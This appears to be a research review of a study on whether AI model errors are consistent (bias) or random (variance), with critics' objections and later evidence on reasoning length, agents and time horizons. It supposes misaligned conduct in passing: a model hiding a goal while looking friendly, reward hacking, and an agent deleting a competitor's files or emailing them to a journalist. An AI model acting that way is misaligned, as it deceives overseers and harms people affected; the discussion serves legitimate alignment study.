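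Developers also offer a setting that lets a model reason for longer. Raising it improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This drop was much smaller than the rise in error-incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

Averaging several attempts helped more. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and doesn't change the bias. With a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.4, averaging eight answers would cut the variance to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.2. Averaging is rarely practical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. It also wouldn't correct a consistently wrong goal. The GPT-2 model with the flipped reward wrote explicit text in response to every passage, so averaging its outputs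 wouldn't have helped.

### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether a growing model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They used a mathematical function shaped like a bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The bowl's lowest point is at x = b, and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. A simple program started at random points and took small downhill steps of fixed length. The team recorded 20,000 of these paths and trained small language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each next step as a string of digits. Each model then had to descend from 4,096 new starting points, following its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

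Larger models followed the correct path for longer. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions.

According to the critique, the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability. At some point they could no longer follow the path and stalled, which made their errors more consistent without giving them a different goal. This objection is convincing, because a stalled model is more like the robot stuck in a corner than the one that heads for the flower bed. The models always chose their most probable next digit, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from chance. The experiment shows that following a long path accurately is hard to learn, but it didn't include a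 wrong goal that the models could have learned instead.

### No error in the objective

The same is true of the study's other tests. The researchers believe that none of their tasks had a meaningful mistake in the objective. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = B_train + B_spec

B_train is the model's average deviation from the objective used in training, and B_spec is that objective's deviation from the one the makers intended. As models improve, B_train and the variance should both shrink, but better training does not reduce B_spec. The researchers worry that B_spec would then make up most of the error.

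For example, suppose a model's error consists of 0.1 from B_train, 0.2 from B_spec and 0.3 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. If training removes nine tenths of both B_train and variance, they fall to 0.01 and 0.03 while B_spec stays at 0.2, and error-incoherence falls to 0.125. The model is now much more capable, and the makers' mistake accounts for 0.2 of its remaining 0.24 error.

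The study therefore measures how models fail when their makers specified the task correctly. It is evidence against expecting wrong goals to appear by themselves in such training, but it provides little evidence about the effects of specification errors. Hägele and colleagues similarly conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. Other experiments suggest that errors in training often have consistent effects. Examples are the grader that accepted near misses on one side of the right answer and the maze agents with orderly preferences among objects.

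Bias can also occur without redirection toward a wrong goal. A model that has learned a false fact about chemistry will give the same wrong answer every time, but better knowledge would correct that error, whereas it would not correct a wrong goal.

### Objections to the measure

The critic mainly objects that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand hardly ever errs, yet its error-incoherence is 0.999. The critic asks why anyone should conclude that such a model will not coherently pursue goals against people's interests. A broken model that always gives the same output also counts as perfectly coherent by this measure.

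Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the study's last author, accepted the point about the broken model but thought people would be much better off with the nearly perfect one. If it pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, he expected that goal to vary between copies of the model and over time. He made an exception for harmful goals that training had directly instilled.

Another of the study's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR 2026 listing still uses "incoherence", while a later version uses "error-incoherence". The same author added that the study does not measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. This is a serious gap when looking for redirection. If an agent skilfully deleted every file that mentions a competitor in one run, and skilfully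 emailed them all to a journalist in another, each run would be a case of redirection, but the measure would count the difference between them as variance.

The critic also says the study assumes that models don't hide their goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its makers did not want. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but until then, as the critic answered, it could look friendly and make only random mistakes. Such a model would have little reason to answer a science quiz wrongly.

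The researchers also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each step of the output depends on earlier steps, and only a tiny fraction of such systems optimise a fixed objective. The critic replied, quoting an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that an equally tiny fraction write grammatical English, yet training produces those anyway. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was the point, because developers have to work for every useful property. The argument therefore shows only that good optimisers don't arise by accident, which few people would dispute given how much companies spend on training.

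One commenter gave a better reason to take the measurements seriously. If capabilities generalise further than alignment, as Soares predicts, a model in a new situation should competently pursue the wrong goal. Its errors should be consistent, because a skilled system has little reason to act at random. Inconsistent errors would count against the prediction, though the commenter considered this evidence extremely weak. Sohl-Dickstein gives it more weight, because he trusts measured trends in the consistent and random parts of a model's error more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

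### Harder questions or longer reasoning?

Another critic doubts that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, even when comparing attempts at the same question. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the four options, while a long one can plausibly justify all of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it.

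*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) provides some indirect support for the view that long reasoning is a symptom of difficulty. It tested models on choices in long tasks where the right answer depends on how the later work turns out. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned longest on the class of choices where they were least accurate. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest lowered Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised Luna's by 2.2. But the test measured accuracy, not consistency, so it doesn't settle the matter. For predicting what happens on hard tasks, it may not matter much whether difficulty or long reasoning is the cause, since these tasks usually involve both.

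Another commenter called the main finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes but give no reason to expect more misalignment, so the share of error due to mistakes must rise. This argument makes the finding trivial only if all mistakes are random. Widespread misconceptions produce consistent mistakes, and harder questions could just as well have exposed more of those.

Another criticism is that the measure combines several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for a danger that one question would have revealed, or consider everything relevant and still weigh it wrongly. The critic who raised this proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision and, separately, giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for information. Failures that remain after both changes would reflect the model's values.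 The critic expects few to remain, and if that is right, most of these errors are capability failures. Testing this would provide better evidence about wrong goals than measuring the variance again.

### Evidence from later models

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the whole study on models released since, but several have measured how consistently newer models err. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had models answer each question 20 times and examined the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to match, and on many questions they were all identical. They matched more in larger models and in those designed for reasoning.

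This doesn't contradict the hot mess findings, because the two studies measure different things. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise has an error-incoherence of 0.4. Shen and Yao look only at the wrong answers and would call them fully concentrated. Their choice of questions also favours consistent errors, so their results can't show how common these errors are overall.

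They also show when repeated attempts stop helping. Let *p* be the share of right answers and κ the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. A majority vote over many attempts will be right if

p − κ · (1 − p) > 0

When *p* is 0.4 and κ is 0.5, the result is 0.1, so more attempts make the right answer more likely to win. Raising κ to 0.8 lowers the result to −0.08, and more attempts then favor the wrong answer. More reasoning doesn't always help either. When Qwen3-8B took a test of reasoning about stories, first without reasoning and then with it, 61.9% of its initially wrong answers stayed the same. On a broader test of knowledge, 26.2% did.

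Agents show a similar mixture. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested 22 leading models three times on each of 108 tasks using software tools. In 515 combinations of model and task, about 22% of the total, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Three attempts don't reveal all the variation, because a model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will still pass all three attempts in 73% of cases.

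*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and found that agents that repeated the same sequence of actions were generally right more often, but on hard tasks the pattern reversed. Of 61 cases where an agent behaved consistently, the grader marked 52 wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different wording, so the agent was consistently wrong in roughly 36 of the 61. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is right on hard tasks.

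Some of the inconsistency comes from the software that runs the model and the environment it works in, rather than from the model's choices. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that results varied even at a temperature of 0, a setting that should make a model always choose its most probable next word.

The closest test of a flaw in the task itself is *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave 38 models graduate economics exam questions with and without a misleading detail. The detail reduced the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the models' explanations remained coherent. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for each type of reasoning model, although the types differed in how consistently they gave the same wrong answer. A flaw in the question could therefore lead a model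 to reason coherently toward the wrong answer, which is closer to redirecting capability than to destroying it.

### How long models stay on course

Several critics found it odd to predict growing incoherence while developers train models to work on increasingly long tasks. The best-known measure of this progress is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success changes with that time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

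*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Ratios between horizons can also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

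Longer horizons don't contradict the hot mess findings, because horizons measure how often models succeed, not how they fail. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of going off course in a random direction at each step, which gives it an even chance of completing 693 steps. Halving the risk doubles that to 1,386 steps, but the failures are as random as before. Horizons also don't distinguish a model that passes every task half the time from one that always passes the same half of the tasks, though the two have very different error-incoherence.

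*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker where success depends on judgment. When they had to design new evaluations of AI, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Error-incoherence is hard to calculate for such work because, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, the measure needs a well-defined target, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. A useless evaluation could result from confusion or from consistently pursuing the wrong qualities.
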